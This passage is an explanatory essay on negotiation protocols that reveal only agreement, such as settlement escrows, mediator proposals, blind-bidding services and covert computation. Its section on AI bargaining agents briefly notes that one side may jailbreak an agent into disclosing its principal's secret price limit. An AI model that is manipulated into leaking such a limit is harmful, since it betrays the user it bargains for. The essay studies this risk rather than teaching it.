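# Negotiation protocols that reveal only agreement

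## Why neither side will concede first

In an agreement-only protocol, each side submits its concessions in secret and learns the other's, or the resulting deal, only if the two sets are compatible. Mediators have long worked this way informally. Lawyers, economists and cryptographers have designed formal versions, and AI agents that bargain for people and firms are now possible users too. All of these designs address an old problem. Two parties can both be ready to accept terms somewhere in the middle and still fail to reach them, because whoever proposes those terms first is worse off if the other refuses.

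### Limits and overlap

A party's limit is the worst terms it would still accept. Economists call this the reservation value. In a negotiation over price, they call it the reservation price, which is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will take. If the seller's limit is no higher than the buyer's, the prices from the seller's limit to the buyer's form the overlap, which negotiators call the zone of possible agreement. In the standard set-up, which *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) adapts for AI negotiators, each party knows only its own limit at the outset, so it has to infer from the other's offers and messages whether an overlap exists and how large it is.

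Suppose the selling agent for a used machine will take no less than 80 and the buying agent will pay up to 100, so both would accept any price from 80 to 100. A sale at price *p* gives the seller's side a gain of *p* − 80 and the buyer's side a gain of 100 − *p*. These gains always add up to 20, so the price only determines how the two sides divide the 20. If they can't agree on a price, neither side gains anything.

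Naming one's limit is the obvious way to find out whether a deal is possible, but the side that does so gets a worse price. A buyer who hears "80" has no reason to offer 85. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by having two copies of the same language model bargain as buyer and seller over a single item. In the shortest version, one side made an offer and the other could only accept or reject it. When the agents knew only that some mutually profitable price existed, sellers using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 who made the offer took 68.8% of the gain in completed deals. When both sides could see the exact limits, those sellers took 97.3%, which in the machine sale would mean a price of about 99.50. Longer conversations reduced the sellers' share to 74.5% with six messages, and some other models came close to an even split once they had time to reply.

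### The cost of moving first

Few negotiators would announce their limit, but a smaller concession has the same problem to a lesser degree. Suppose the seller has opened at 98 and the buyer at 82, and both would accept 90, for a gain of 10 each. If the seller proposes 90 and the buyer refuses, the seller cannot usefully withdraw the proposal, because the buyer now knows that the seller's limit is 90 or lower. The talks then resume between 82 and 90 instead of between 82 and 98. The table gives each side's gain, assuming for simplicity that the parties split whatever difference remains after one of them has moved, and that the talks collapse if neither does.

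| | Buyer proposes 90 | Buyer stays at 82 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller proposes 90 | Price 90: seller 10, buyer 10 | Price 86: seller 6, buyer 14 |
| Seller stays at 98 | Price 94: seller 14, buyer 6 | No sale: both 0 |

Game theorists call this pattern Chicken. Each side does best if it holds its position while the other concedes, but it would rather concede than see the talks collapse. A seller who expects the buyer to concede has reason to wait, and so does a buyer who expects the seller to concede. If both wait long enough, the machine goes unsold.

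*Mediation*, by Jarque, Ponsatí and Sakovics, presents an economic model of mediated bargaining in which a party that concedes loses in two ways. It accepts a smaller share of the gains, and it damages its bargaining position by showing that it is the weaker side. In the table, the seller's first loss is the drop from 98 to 90, and the second is the further drop from 90 to 86. The first loss is unavoidable, but the second arises only because the other side sees a concession that it has refused.

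Much of the practical evidence comes from litigation. *Settlement Escrows* (Gertner and Miller, 1994) reports that attorneys often resist proposing a settlement first for fear of signalling a weak case. Its proposed remedy is a settlement escrow, an agent who holds both sides' secret offers and announces a deal only if they cross. Attorneys have good reason to hesitate. A defendant who makes a reasonable offer early may prompt the plaintiff to spend more on discovery, the pre-trial search for evidence, and gives up any chance that the plaintiff will drop the suit. The first figure can also anchor later bargaining, and people tend to discount a concession merely because an adversary made it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. Gertner and Miller also cite Herbert Kritzer's study of ordinary civil cases, in which high opening demands by plaintiffs and low opening offers by defendants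 correlated with better results for the side that made them. Gertner and Miller treat this correlation with some caution.

### Private and common values

How much a party loses by revealing its limit depends on what the other side can infer from it. With private values, a party that learns the other's limit learns nothing about what the item is worth to itself. Gertner and Miller's example is a worker's alternative wage. An employer who discovers that the worker has no better offer learns how hard to bargain, but the worker's labour is worth as much to the firm as before. The machine sale is also a case of private values if the seller's 80 is what the machine still earns in the seller's workshop and the buyer's 100 is what it would earn in the buyer's.

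With common values, one party's limit is evidence about what the item is worth to the other. If the seller would take 80 because it knows the bearings are worn, a buyer who hears "80" should start to doubt its own limit of 100.

Lawsuits involve common values because both sides are estimating the same future judgment. Suppose a plaintiff knows that her damages are 60. The defendant is certain to lose but knows only that the damages are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 200, so he expects to pay 100. A trial would cost each side 10. The plaintiff will therefore accept no less than 50, the award minus her costs, and the defendant will pay up to 110, the expected award plus his costs. The overlap is 60. If the plaintiff asks for 60 and the defendant correctly infers her damages from the demand, he will pay no more than 70, and the overlap shrinks to 20. Under private values, the demand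 would also have weakened her bargaining position, but the overlap would have stayed the same. Gertner and Miller conclude that common values can cause longer delays than private values, and that litigants therefore have more to gain from secrecy.

They treat honest differences of opinion as a milder case. Two lawyers who have seen the same file may rate the plaintiff's chances differently. A defendant who discovers that the plaintiff is pessimistic about her chances learns that she will settle for less, but learns nothing new about the file.

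### The two audiences

Onlookers and later opponents, as well as the current opponent, draw conclusions from a concession. These conclusions shape the conceding party's reputation for resolve, which is others' belief that it will accept losses rather than yield. Nobody can observe resolve directly, and anyone can claim to have it, so outsiders judge mostly by past conduct.

The effect of backing down on reputation has been studied mainly in conflicts between states. In *What American Credibility Myth?*, published in War on the Rocks, the political scientists Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argue that a country faces more challenges after it is seen to back down and fewer after it stands firm. They were answering an argument that such worries are largely misplaced, and they grant that policymakers may at times overestimate how much reputation matters. Scholars of international relations still disagree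 on the question. In commercial disputes, the future opponents who might learn of a concession are easier to identify. *How to Manage Final Offers in Mediation*, from the British dispute-resolution body CEDR, singles out professional litigants such as insurers, for whom it matters that a "final" offer really is final. An insurer that improves an offer it called final gives the next claimant's lawyer a reason to hold out.

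A concession can hurt a seller with the current buyer during bargaining and with later buyers after the sale. In the machine sale, the buyer's inference hurts the seller only if the buyer refuses and the bargaining continues. Once the machine has sold for 90, the buyer can do nothing with the knowledge that the seller was willing to accept 90. But if the seller has forty more machines to sell, and later buyers learn that it opened at 98, held out for a month and then sold at 85, they have a reason to wait a month themselves. Gertner and Miller accordingly list a defendant's wish to keep a reputation for toughness among the causes of impasse that secret offers seem less likely to cure.

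A reputational deadlock is a conflict that continues, although both sides prefer a deal, because each fears what its opponent or onlookers will infer if it concedes. The term excludes disputes in which no terms are acceptable to both sides. If a seller needs at least 100 and a buyer can pay only 80, they have a sound reason not to agree, and no procedure could or should bring them together. From outside, the two situations look identical because in both, neither side will move.

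### Concessions with a condition attached

A conditional concession takes effect only if the other side makes a matching one, and otherwise stays secret. The first property is familiar from game theory. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) illustrates it with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both cooperate. If one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the dilemma is solved, because the other player now does best by cooperating. The paper's real-world example is a compact among US states, whose members will give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough states have joined.

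The compact is public, however, so everyone can see which states have signed while the condition remains unmet. A negotiator who fears looking weak also needs their acceptance to stay secret unless the other side accepts too, and mediators have long provided this. John Dunlop, a former US Secretary of Labor and a leading authority on dispute resolution, described the practice in 1984 in a passage that Jarque and colleagues quote. He observed that near the end of a negotiation, any move may look like a readiness to go all the way to the other side's position. But if one side accepts a proposal separately and conditionally, telling only the mediator, this "does not prejudice the position of that side if there is no agreement". A mediator will often get each side's acceptance in this way, then call them together and tell them they have already agreed.

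In the machine sale, a mediator privately asks each agent whether it would accept 90. If both say yes, the seller gains 10. If the seller says yes and the buyer says no, the mediator reports only that there is no deal, and the seller's public price stays at 98. The seller no longer risks ending up with 6 by conceding alone, and the buyer can no longer hope to gain 14 by waiting for the seller to concede publicly. Secrecy doesn't make the agents candid, since the buyer can still reject 90 in the hope that the mediator will propose 86, but it removes the penalty for conceding first.

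### Agents that bargain for others

Firms have begun to hand bargaining over to software. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses AI agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. For *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic interviewed 69 of its employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices, then let copies of its Claude model trade for them. The agents closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without going back to anyone for approval.

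Such an agent has to carry its principal's limit into the conversation. Erdogan and colleagues give the case of a user who hopes to pay $500 but would go to $1,000 if necessary. The buying agent needs the second figure to know when to walk away, but the same figure would show the selling agent how far it can push. The usual precaution is to instruct the agent to keep the limit secret. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, orders the buying agent never to reveal its reservation price in a message, and in the same prompt tells it to work out the other side's hidden characteristics from its prices and language. Such an instruction is a weak safeguard. Anthropic warns that one party may jailbreak an agent, manipulating it into disclosing what it should keep to itself. In Anthropic's own market, one agent looking for a bicycle told everyone, unprompted, that it had up to $100 to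 spend. The seller asked $75 and the two settled at $65, so the disclosure did no visible harm, but these were colleagues trading household goods in a market that Anthropic had not made especially competitive.

It is less clear whether AI agents deadlock as people do. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over supply contracts in which only the buyer knew the state of demand. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time, but took 2.98 rounds on average against 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. Under the study's assumptions about the cost of waiting, the delay consumed between 21% and 34% of the achievable gains. This is slowness more than deadlock, and Liang and Xu attribute part of it to stronger models searching through more proposals for a better contract. Erdogan and colleagues found that, with four messages allowed, pairs of GPT-5.1 agents missed a deal in 30%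 of cases even though both had been told that a profitable price existed. Showing the agents each other's exact limits cut the failures to under 7% but made the deals much less even, with the average score falling from 0.84 to 0.24 on a scale where an even split scores 1. Neither experiment gave the agents a reputation to protect, so neither can show a reputational deadlock.

An agreement-only protocol would let such agents test for a deal without exposing their limits, provided that an intermediary receives their secret concessions. The intermediary can be a person, such as a mediator or an escrow agent, whose discretion both sides have to trust. It can be a cryptographic computation in which two parties jointly work out whether their figures are compatible without either revealing its figure to anyone. Or it can be a program, possibly an AI model, running in a protected area of a processor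 that produces signed evidence of which program is inside. The parties then rely on the maker of the chip and on their own reading of the code. In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues named AI mediators, cryptographic computation on private data and trusted hardware as possible aids to cooperation between parties whose interests conflict.

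## What a protocol that reveals only agreement still reveals

An agreement-only protocol is easiest to analyse as a function, a rule that turns two secret inputs into one result. In the machine sale, the seller enters a demand, *s*, and the buyer enters a bid, *b*. If *s* is no higher than *b*, both receive a deal at a price that the rule computes from *s* and *b*. Otherwise both receive only "no deal". A mediator, a court clerk or a cryptographic program can apply the rule. The choice affects whom the parties have to trust, but not the result.

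Leakage is whatever a party can infer about the other's input from the result and its own input. No implementation can prevent it, because each party has to receive the result and already knows what it entered. Cryptographers' definitions of security therefore allow for it. Lindell's survey *Secure Multiparty Computation* states that "parties should learn their output and nothing else". *Covert Two-Party Computation*, by von Ahn, Hopper and Langford, gives a more exact definition, under which a protocol is secure if a program that knows only the result could forge a record of the exchange that nobody could feasibly tell from a real one. A party could then have produced the record without the other's help, so it learned nothing from the messages beyond the result. Even a protocol that meets this definition leaks everything that follows from the result, so the parties' choice of which function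 to compute matters before any question of cryptography or trust arises.

### Yes or no to a fixed proposal

When a mediator privately asks a buyer and a seller whether they would accept 90, the result is "deal" only if both say yes. A buyer who says yes therefore learns the seller's answer from the result, while a buyer who says no learns nothing about the seller, because the result is "no deal" either way.

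This asymmetry protects the side that needs protection, since a buyer who refuses can't tell whether the seller was willing. The seller learns that the buyer refused, but a refusal only makes the buyer look firm, and the seller would have seen it in open bargaining anyway. Von Ahn and colleagues give the usual textbook example, in which two people want to know whether they are attracted to each other. If Bob isn't interested in Alice, he doesn't learn whether she is interested in him.

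About thirty US states have a mutual consent registry for adopted people and their biological parents, which releases names only if both sides agree (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012, *Information Escrows*). How much a failed request reveals depends on how the registry treats silence. About twenty-two states presume that a parent who has filed nothing does not consent, so an adopted person who gets no match can't tell whether the parent refused or never heard of the registry. In the other eight, silence counts as consent and a parent who wants to remain unknown has to file an affidavit, so an adopted person who gets no name can infer that the parent filed one.

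### Secret prices

A single proposal works only if somebody has already found a price that both sides might accept. A settlement escrow instead lets each side name its own figure, and it usually splits the difference. When there is a deal, this midpoint rule lets each side calculate the other's figure. If the seller enters 80 and the buyer enters 100, the price is 90. The buyer can double the price and subtract its own bid to get 2 × 90 − 100 = 80, and the seller can do the same to get 2 × 90 − 80 = 100. If both sides entered their true limits, each now knows that it could have pushed the other 10 further.

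Gertner and Miller, whose escrow uses the midpoint, point out that this knowledge comes too late to use because the case has settled. That is true of a single lawsuit between strangers, but a buyer who needs another machine next year can use the 80 in that negotiation.

Moving the price closer to one side's bid does little to hide the bids, because each party can still work out the other's bid as long as both affect the price. Ayres and Unkovic trace the midpoint rule to a 1983 paper by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson, who also considered giving a larger share of the overlap to the side with more bargaining power. A rule reveals less when it stops taking one bid into account. Ayres and Unkovic describe such a rule at Cybersettle, an online service for settling claims, which never sets a price more than 20% above the plaintiff's demand. With an offer of $100,000 and a demand of $5,000,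 the case settles for $6,000 instead of the midpoint of $52,500. The defendant can still work out the demand by dividing the price by 1.2, but the plaintiff learns only that the defendant offered at least $7,000, the lowest offer at which the cap applies.

A fixed price reveals less. If both sides say yes to 90, the buyer learns that the seller would take 90 or less, and the seller learns that the buyer would pay 90 or more. But a fixed price misses some possible deals. If the seller needs 92 and the buyer would pay 100, their limits overlap, but the seller will say no to 90. Suppose each side's limit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200, the two limits are independent, and everyone answers honestly. The limits then overlap half the time, but both sides accept a fixed price of 100 only a quarter of the time. The missed deals tend to be less valuable, so the fixed price still captures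 three-quarters of the total possible gains.

The intermediary could instead draw the price at random from the overlap, in this case from 80 to 100. A buyer who bid 100 and sees a price of 90 knows that the seller's demand was no higher than 90, but can't calculate it exactly. The buyer can still estimate it, because a price of 90 is more likely to come from a narrow range such as 85 to 100 than from a wide one such as 10 to 100. If the buyer initially thought the demand equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, a random price of 90 gives a 30% chance that it was above 80, compared with 11% for a fixed price of 90. Repeated sales reveal more. If the seller enters 80 for each of forty machines, buyers who compare prices will notice that the lowest ones cluster just above 80.

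| Rule | What a buyer who would pay 100 learns from a sale at 90 | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the two bids | The seller's demand was exactly 80 | Each side recovers the other's bid |
| Fixed price of 90 | The seller's demand was 90 or less | Misses any overlap that lies wholly above or below 90 |
| Random price from the overlap | The seller's demand was 90 or less, and more likely close to 90 | Chance decides how the parties divide the gain |

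An intermediary could also announce only that the bids met and leave the parties to settle the price. That discloses the least about the bids, but the parties then have to haggle, each knowing that the other has room to move.

### What a failed bid reveals

Suppose the seller believes that the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200, and enters a demand of 100. The result is "no deal". If the buyer bid its true limit, that limit is below 100, and the seller's average estimate of it falls from 100 to 50. If the seller suspects that buyers bid a fifth below their limits, it can infer only that the buyer's limit is below 125.

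How much a party learns from a failure depends on how generous its own bid was. A demand of 199 would almost certainly fail, so the seller learns almost nothing about the buyer when it does. A demand of 20 that fails shows that the buyer is hardly interested, but the seller had to risk selling very cheaply to find that out. Gertner and Miller make the same point about a defendant who offers so little that no plaintiff would accept. He can't conclude anything about the strength of the plaintiff's case when they don't settle.

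Also, a failure can only make each side look tougher to the other. Suppose the seller enters 90 and the buyer enters 60. The buyer infers that the seller wants more than 60, but doesn't learn that the seller would accept 90, as it would have from an open proposal of 90.

Gertner and Miller find a drawback in this. In the lawsuit described earlier, the defendant would pay up to 110 to avoid a trial over damages that he thinks are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200. Suppose he offers 50 through an escrow and learns that there is no settlement. A plaintiff who enters her true limit asks for her damages minus her trial costs of 10, so he concludes that her damages exceed 60. The average of the remaining possibilities is 130, and with his own costs he will now pay up to 140. If a plaintiff with small damages enters nothing, he wrongly draws the same conclusion about her, which gives her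 a reason to hold back. Gertner and Miller therefore claim only that an escrow reduces the penalty for making a reasonable offer, and they leave the size of the reduction to be measured by experiment.

A failure is weaker evidence about the other side's limit if that side may not have taken part. Suppose the seller who demanded 100 thinks there is an even chance that the buyer entered no bid at all. The failure then lowers the chance that the buyer would pay more than 100 from one half to one third, because a willing buyer may have stayed away. If both sides had to take part and bid honestly, the chance would fall to zero. Ayres and Unkovic report that when Nebraska offered litigants an escrow in the early 2000s, most of the offers apparently met no counter-offer, so a failure there was little evidence of the opponent's limit.

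### Probing with repeated bids

A second attempt lets a party learn more. If the seller could repeatedly ask whether the buyer's bid was at least some figure, and walk away from any match, it could halve the range of possible bids each time. Seven questions would reduce a range of 200 to less than 2. The seller would then know the buyer's limit to within 2 without committing to any price.

The same problem arises with yes-or-no proposals if there is no penalty for saying yes. Ayres and Unkovic describe a 2004 matching service for graduating students at Yale, in which students secretly listed the people they were interested in and the system notified only pairs who had listed each other. The 773 participants submitted 5,143 names, an average of more than six each, and produced 856 matches. Anyone who listed everybody would find out who had listed them, and a match with that person would be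 weak evidence of their interest. A later service, GoodCrush, limited each user to five names.

Binding bids make this kind of probing expensive. In Gertner and Miller's design, the plaintiff's offer can include a request to dismiss her claim, which takes effect if the bids cross and the defendant pays the average. Von Ahn and colleagues similarly suggest that when two companies compare private records, the result could come with a signed contract under which a company that falsified its records owes an enormous fine.

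In the machine sale, suppose the seller's limit is 80 and the buyer has a standing bid of 90. A seller who tries 100 and then 50 must sell at 70, the midpoint of 50 and 90, and loses 10. But binding bids don't stop the seller from lowering its demand in small steps. If it enters 100, then 95, then 90, it sells at 90 and takes the whole gain, whereas an honest demand of 80 at the start would have brought 85. The buyer who left its bid in place learned nothing new from the second failure, since the first had already shown that the seller was asking more than 90. In repeated rounds, a party that keeps its bid fixed reveals information about it to a party that keeps changing its own.

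The buyer can foresee this and start low, in which case the two sides are haggling again, through a machine. A litigant who expects a second round can try an aggressive figure in the first and save the reasonable one for later, so Gertner and Miller recommend a single attempt if the parties will learn nothing new before trial. If discovery brings out new evidence, they think a second escrow afterwards may be worthwhile, even though fewer cases then settle in the first. Cybersettle gives the parties up to three rounds.

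### Auctions, arbitration and secret deals

An agreement-only protocol never reveals a losing bid, whereas a sealed-bid auction may keep bids secret only until it closes. Public bodies, for example, often open all the bids when they award contracts, so a contractor that bids low and loses has shown its competitors how low it was willing to go.

An arbitrator can impose a result worse for one party than its limit. A settlement escrow can't do this to a party that enters its true limit or something more demanding. Gertner and Miller note that a litigant can also opt out altogether by demanding an astronomical sum or offering nothing. They contrast the escrow with non-binding arbitration, which promotes settlement by giving both sides a neutral person's opinion of their cases, while the escrow promotes it by keeping information from passing between them.

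A secret deal hides the terms of an agreement, or even its existence, from outsiders, but the parties themselves know every offer they made. A seller with forty more machines to sell might want a confidential contract so that later buyers don't see the price. That contract wouldn't hide a refused offer from the present buyer. An agreement-only protocol does, and the parties can still publish the final price or keep it confidential.

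### Common knowledge

Hiding a concession can matter even when negotiators already have a good idea of each other's limits, because what both sides believe may not be common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when both sides know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Ayres and Nalebuff (1997), in *Common Knowledge As A Barrier To Negotiation*, observe that someone who discloses a fact also discloses that they know it, and learns that the listener now knows it too.

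Ayres and Nalebuff give examples in which negotiators want to convey a fact without making it common knowledge. It may be useful for one side to understand what will happen if the talks fail, for instance, but stating the consequences plainly can come across as a threat or an insult. In simple models of bargaining, by contrast, common knowledge can only help, and the two sides would agree at once if each side's best alternative to a deal were common knowledge.

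Their argument helps to explain what an agreement-only protocol adds when the parties have few real secrets. Suppose the buyer is already 90% sure that the seller would accept a price of 90. If the seller secretly says yes to 90 and the buyer says no, the buyer remains 90% sure. An open offer would have raised that figure only to 100%, but it would also have made the seller's willingness common knowledge. The buyer could then insist on starting the next session from 90, and the seller could not hold to 98 without both knowing it was a pretence. Ayres and Unkovic apply the same reasoning to personal relationships. They expect escrows for mutual interest to be most valuable where common knowledge of one person's interest would damage an existing relationship. Two colleagues can work together comfortably while one suspects that the other is attracted to them, but find it much harder after a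 refused invitation.

### Whether taking part can be hidden

Proposing to use the protocol can itself reveal information. Gertner and Miller expect escrows to be most useful to litigants with weak cases, since those cases are the most likely to settle in one. An opponent who receives a proposal to set up an escrow may therefore conclude that the proposer's case is weak, which may deter both sides from proposing one. Agreeing on an escrow in the original contract does not fully solve this problem, because a party that raises the subject may seem to expect a dispute.

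Their remedy is for the court to open an escrow in every case unless the parties have contracted out of it. Neither side has to propose it, and the escrow agent never reveals whether either side made an offer unless the offers cross. A litigant who makes no offer therefore looks the same as one whose serious offer did not cross the other side's.

Von Ahn and colleagues wanted the same protection without a court. They note that the romantic example is "not entirely logical", because asking someone to run a secure test of mutual attraction already gives the answer away. Covert computation avoids this by hiding the protocol's messages inside ordinary-looking correspondence. A published convention fixes the starting point, such as the first message after 5pm, so that nobody has to issue an invitation. Each party that wants to take part begins there without knowing whether the other has. If both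 took part and the result is favourable, both learn the result. Otherwise, neither can tell whether the other was running the protocol or just writing normal messages. Disguising a standard protocol as ordinary messages would fool an eavesdropper but not the other party.

One application of covert computation involves two competing online retailers that suspect the same hacker has broken into both. Together they could trace the attacker, but a retailer that admits to a breach may lose customers to its rival if the rival has had none. With the protocol, the retailer reveals its breach only if their combined records identify the hacker.

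Both parties must already know which function they might compute, which role each would play and when to start. *On the Round Complexity of Covert Computation* (Goyal and Jain, 2010) describes the earlier covert protocols as requiring many rounds of messages. A favourable result necessarily reveals that both sides took part. A failure gives a party that took part weaker evidence because, as in the escrow example, "no deal" may mean that the other side refused or that it was never there.

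## Mediators, escrows and blind bidding in practice

Most agreement-only protocols in use today rely on a trusted intermediary. Mediators have long filled this role, Gertner and Miller proposed giving it to a court clerk, and companies have filled it online since about 2000.

### The mediator's proposal

A mediator's proposal is a complete set of settlement terms from the mediator. Mediators generally wait to make one until both sides have stopped changing their positions. The mediator then sends both sides the same terms and a deadline, and each side answers yes or no to the mediator alone, without a counter-offer. The mediator announces a settlement only if both say yes, and otherwise keeps the answers secret. Because the terms come from the mediator, each side should also be less likely to discount them as an opponent's offer, a bias called reactive devaluation.

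The figure can leak information, though, because the mediator chooses it after talking to each side in private. Suppose the buyer of the used machine has told the mediator that it could pay up to 100, and the mediator proposes 95. The seller knows that mediators rarely suggest a price they expect one side to reject, so it believes that the buyer would pay about 95. If the seller says no, it will still believe this in the next round of talks. A mediator can avoid this by proposing the midpoint of the public positions, in this case 90, which reveals nothing new. But that makes no use of what the mediator has learned, and the proposal will fail if the seller needs 92.

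### A court clerk as escrow agent

In Gertner and Miller's settlement escrow, published in its final form in 1995, the parties' own bids determine the price. The clerk of the court, or a private person if both parties agree, receives the bids, and the court imposes the settlement if the bids cross.

The lawyers can keep exchanging open offers while the clerk holds the secret ones, and they can keep negotiating if the escrow doesn't produce a settlement. Economists had already studied sealed bids as a replacement for haggling, assuming the parties would make one attempt and then stop. Gertner and Miller thought it very hard to hold litigants to that, so they modeled only the effect of a court adding an escrow to whatever bargaining already takes place. Their model predicts more and earlier settlements.

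They expected the escrow to cost very little to run. The one sizeable drawback they foresaw was that people might file lawsuits merely to extract a settlement offer, and they didn't expect many to do so. They recommended an experiment in a working court. Nebraska's later experience, in which most offers apparently met no counter-offer, points to a more basic difficulty, which is that an escrow can't settle a case unless both sides use it.

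### Cybersettle's three rounds

Blind bidding is online settlement in which software compares secret bids and reports only whether they meet. Ponte reports in *Throwing Bad Money After Bad* that by 2001 many organisations were competing to resolve disputes online, including Allsettle, which used blind bidding for insurance claims. The best-known service was Cybersettle. Its inventors, Burchetta and Brofman, applied for a patent in 1998 and received it in 2001. *Computerized dispute resolution system and method*, the patent, describes the procedure in detail.

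An insurer, or another organisation that pays claims, enters a case and up to three offers, one for each round. The system then sends the claimant's lawyer a letter of invitation. A lawyer who accepts must agree that any settlement the system reaches will be binding, and then has, for example, thirty days to enter three demands. The software compares the first demand with the first offer, the second with the second and the third with the third. In each round it applies the following rule, whose figures the parties can change by agreement:

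- If the offer is at least as high as the demand, the insurer pays the demand.
- If the offer is lower than the demand but at least 70% of it, the insurer pays the midpoint.
- If the offer is below 70% of the demand but the gap is less than $5,000, the insurer also pays the midpoint.
- In all other cases there is no settlement, and the software permanently deletes both figures before it goes on to the next round.

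In one of the patent's examples, the claimant demands $19,000, $14,000 and $12,000 over three rounds, and the insurer offers $4,500, $6,500 and $8,000. The first two rounds fail. In the third, the offer is only two-thirds of the demand, but the $4,000 gap is small enough for the case to settle, at $10,000.

The second and third parts of the rule create a tolerance, so a case can settle even though the bids haven't met. A party that enters its true limit can therefore get a worse price than that limit, which can't happen in Gertner and Miller's escrow. An insurer that offers $70,000 under the 70% rule may have to pay $85,000, because a demand of $100,000 is just close enough to trigger a settlement at the midpoint. Burchetta and Brofman include a calculator that warns the insurer of this exposure. An insurer whose true limit is $85,000 therefore has good reason to enter only $70,000, and a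 claimant who wants at least $85,000 has the same reason to demand $100,000.

Burchetta and Brofman say that claimants can be realistic "with no risk of appearing irresolute or hesitant", since nobody sees a demand that fails. But if a demand of $100,000 fails under the 70% rule, the claimant learns that the insurer offered less than $70,000 in that round. Burchetta and Brofman therefore go too far when they add that the system doesn't disclose either side's evaluation of the case even indirectly.

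The company seems to have changed its rule. In the patent, a claimant whose demand is below the offer receives only the demand, but in 2012 Ayres and Unkovic described a service that could pay up to 20% more. Google's patent database now lists the patent and its 2005 continuation, also called *Computerized dispute resolution system and method*, as expired.

Cybersettle's main client was New York City, which used it for personal injury claims. The city credited the service with reducing its backlog, according to Indisputably's *Cybersettle and the Value of Online Dispute Resolution*, an undated post on a dispute resolution blog. This is the city's assessment of its own programme, and the post includes none of the city's figures. A lawyer who handled many claims against the city gives a less flattering account in the same post. He said that he and the city's claims adjuster would negotiate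 a figure in the ordinary way and then both type it into Cybersettle, which returned the same figure. The adjuster could then point to the system if anyone asked why he had agreed to pay. The lawyer added that the city used Cybersettle only for small claims, none above five figures.

If this was common, much of the city's success with Cybersettle had little to do with secret bids, because the two sides had already made their concessions openly. The service protected the adjuster from his own employer. Gertner and Miller count conflicts of interest between lawyers and clients among the causes of delay, and the adjuster's worry is a similar problem on the paying side. The lawyer also said he now took smaller claims than before, because cases closed sooner and with less litigation. This resembles the increase in lawsuits that Gertner and Miller had considered, though these may well have been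 genuine claims that were once too small to pursue. However, he is only one lawyer, and the post doesn't show how typical his practice was.

### Smartsettle ONE

Cybersettle's three rounds encourage the stalling that led Gertner and Miller to prefer a single attempt, because a claimant gains nothing by making a reasonable demand in the first round. Smartsettle ONE, from the Canadian company iCan Systems, tries to solve this by giving a better price to the side that moves early. Thiessen and Holt explain how it works in *Resolving Insurance Claims with Smartsettle ONE* (2017). Both work for iCan Systems, and Thiessen is its president.

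The parties first agree on the full text of the settlement except the amount, which they leave blank with a range beside it. Each side then moves two markers along a bar covering the range. One marker is a bid the opponent can see, and the other is a secret bid. When both sides have finished a session, the software checks whether the secret bids overlap. If they do, it announces an amount. If they don't, the secret bids stay secret and the parties can hold another session, which either may declare the last. Thiessen and Holt illustrate this with an invented dispute over disability insurance and a range of $0 to $100,000.

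| Session | Claimant's visible bid | Claimant's secret bid | Insurer's visible bid | Insurer's secret bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80,000 | $55,000 | $25,000 | $40,000 |
| 2 | $70,000 | $48,000 | $30,000 | $54,000 |

In the second session the secret bids overlap by $6,000, and any price from $48,000 to $54,000 would suit both sides. The software weights each side's final bid by the size of that side's last secret move. The claimant moved by $7,000 and the insurer by $14,000, so the insurer's bid counts twice as much:

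(7,000 × 48,000 + 14,000 × 54,000) ÷ 21,000 = 52,000

The claimant gets $4,000 of the overlap and the insurer $2,000. Under this rule, the insurer pays $1,000 more than the midpoint price of $51,000 because it held back in the first session and had to make the larger move in the second.

Graham Ross, a lawyer and mediator who offers the tool for trial or licence, points out in Infolaw's *Smart settlement* that the formula also hides the bids better than the midpoint rule does. To calculate the other side's last bid, a party would also need to know that side's previous secret bid. But a claimant who knows the formula can still narrow the range. The insurer's first secret bid must have been below $55,000, since the first session failed, and was presumably no lower than its visible bid of $25,000. If so, a price of $52,000 means that the insurer's final bid was between $53,000 and $59,000.

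The reward depends only on the size of the last move, so a party can earn it without being generous. Suppose the claimant had stayed at $55,000 in the second session and the insurer had gone up to $58,000. The claimant's last move would be zero, so the price would be $58,000 and the claimant would take the whole overlap after conceding less than in the company's example. The rule therefore gives each side a reason to name a figure early and stick to it. If both do so and their figures don't overlap, there is no deal.

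Two optional features deal with small gaps between bids. Each side can tell the software how far it may extend that side's bid, so secret bids of $45,000 and $55,000 produce a settlement at $50,000 if both sides allow an extension of $5,000. The company was also developing a procedure in which three neutral experts each give a private opinion of a fair figure. The price would be halfway between the middle opinion and whichever side's bid was closest to it. A party that chose this option could end up with a price worse than its last bid.

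Thiessen and Holt expect large savings for insurers but report no settlement rates. Ross describes a single real case, which settled in February 2019. A teacher was suing in the English small claims track for unpaid course fees. Neither side had a lawyer, and more than three months of open offers and a short telephone mediation had failed. With Smartsettle ONE they settled within an hour, after one practice round. Ross sells training in the tool and had set it up for the claimant. One success chosen by a promoter can't show how often the method works, or whether the secret bids mattered more than simply trying again.

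Ross explains why insurers hold back high early offers. An insurer may be willing to pay more at the start of a claim, when settling would save it most of the legal costs, than it will be a year later. But if it openly offered that amount and the claimant refused, the offer would become the minimum in later talks, so the insurer never makes it. With secret bids, it can offer the high figure early and lower it as costs mount.

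### Two experiments

Two laboratory experiments published in 2004 seem to disagree about whether secret bids help people settle. Babcock and Landeo (2004), in *Settlement escrows: an experimental study of a bilateral bargaining game*, followed Gertner and Miller's model of pretrial bargaining and compared bargaining with and without an escrow. When the two sides had different information, significantly more pairs settled with the escrow, and the settlements were a larger percentage of the true damages. Both results support Gertner and Miller's prediction.

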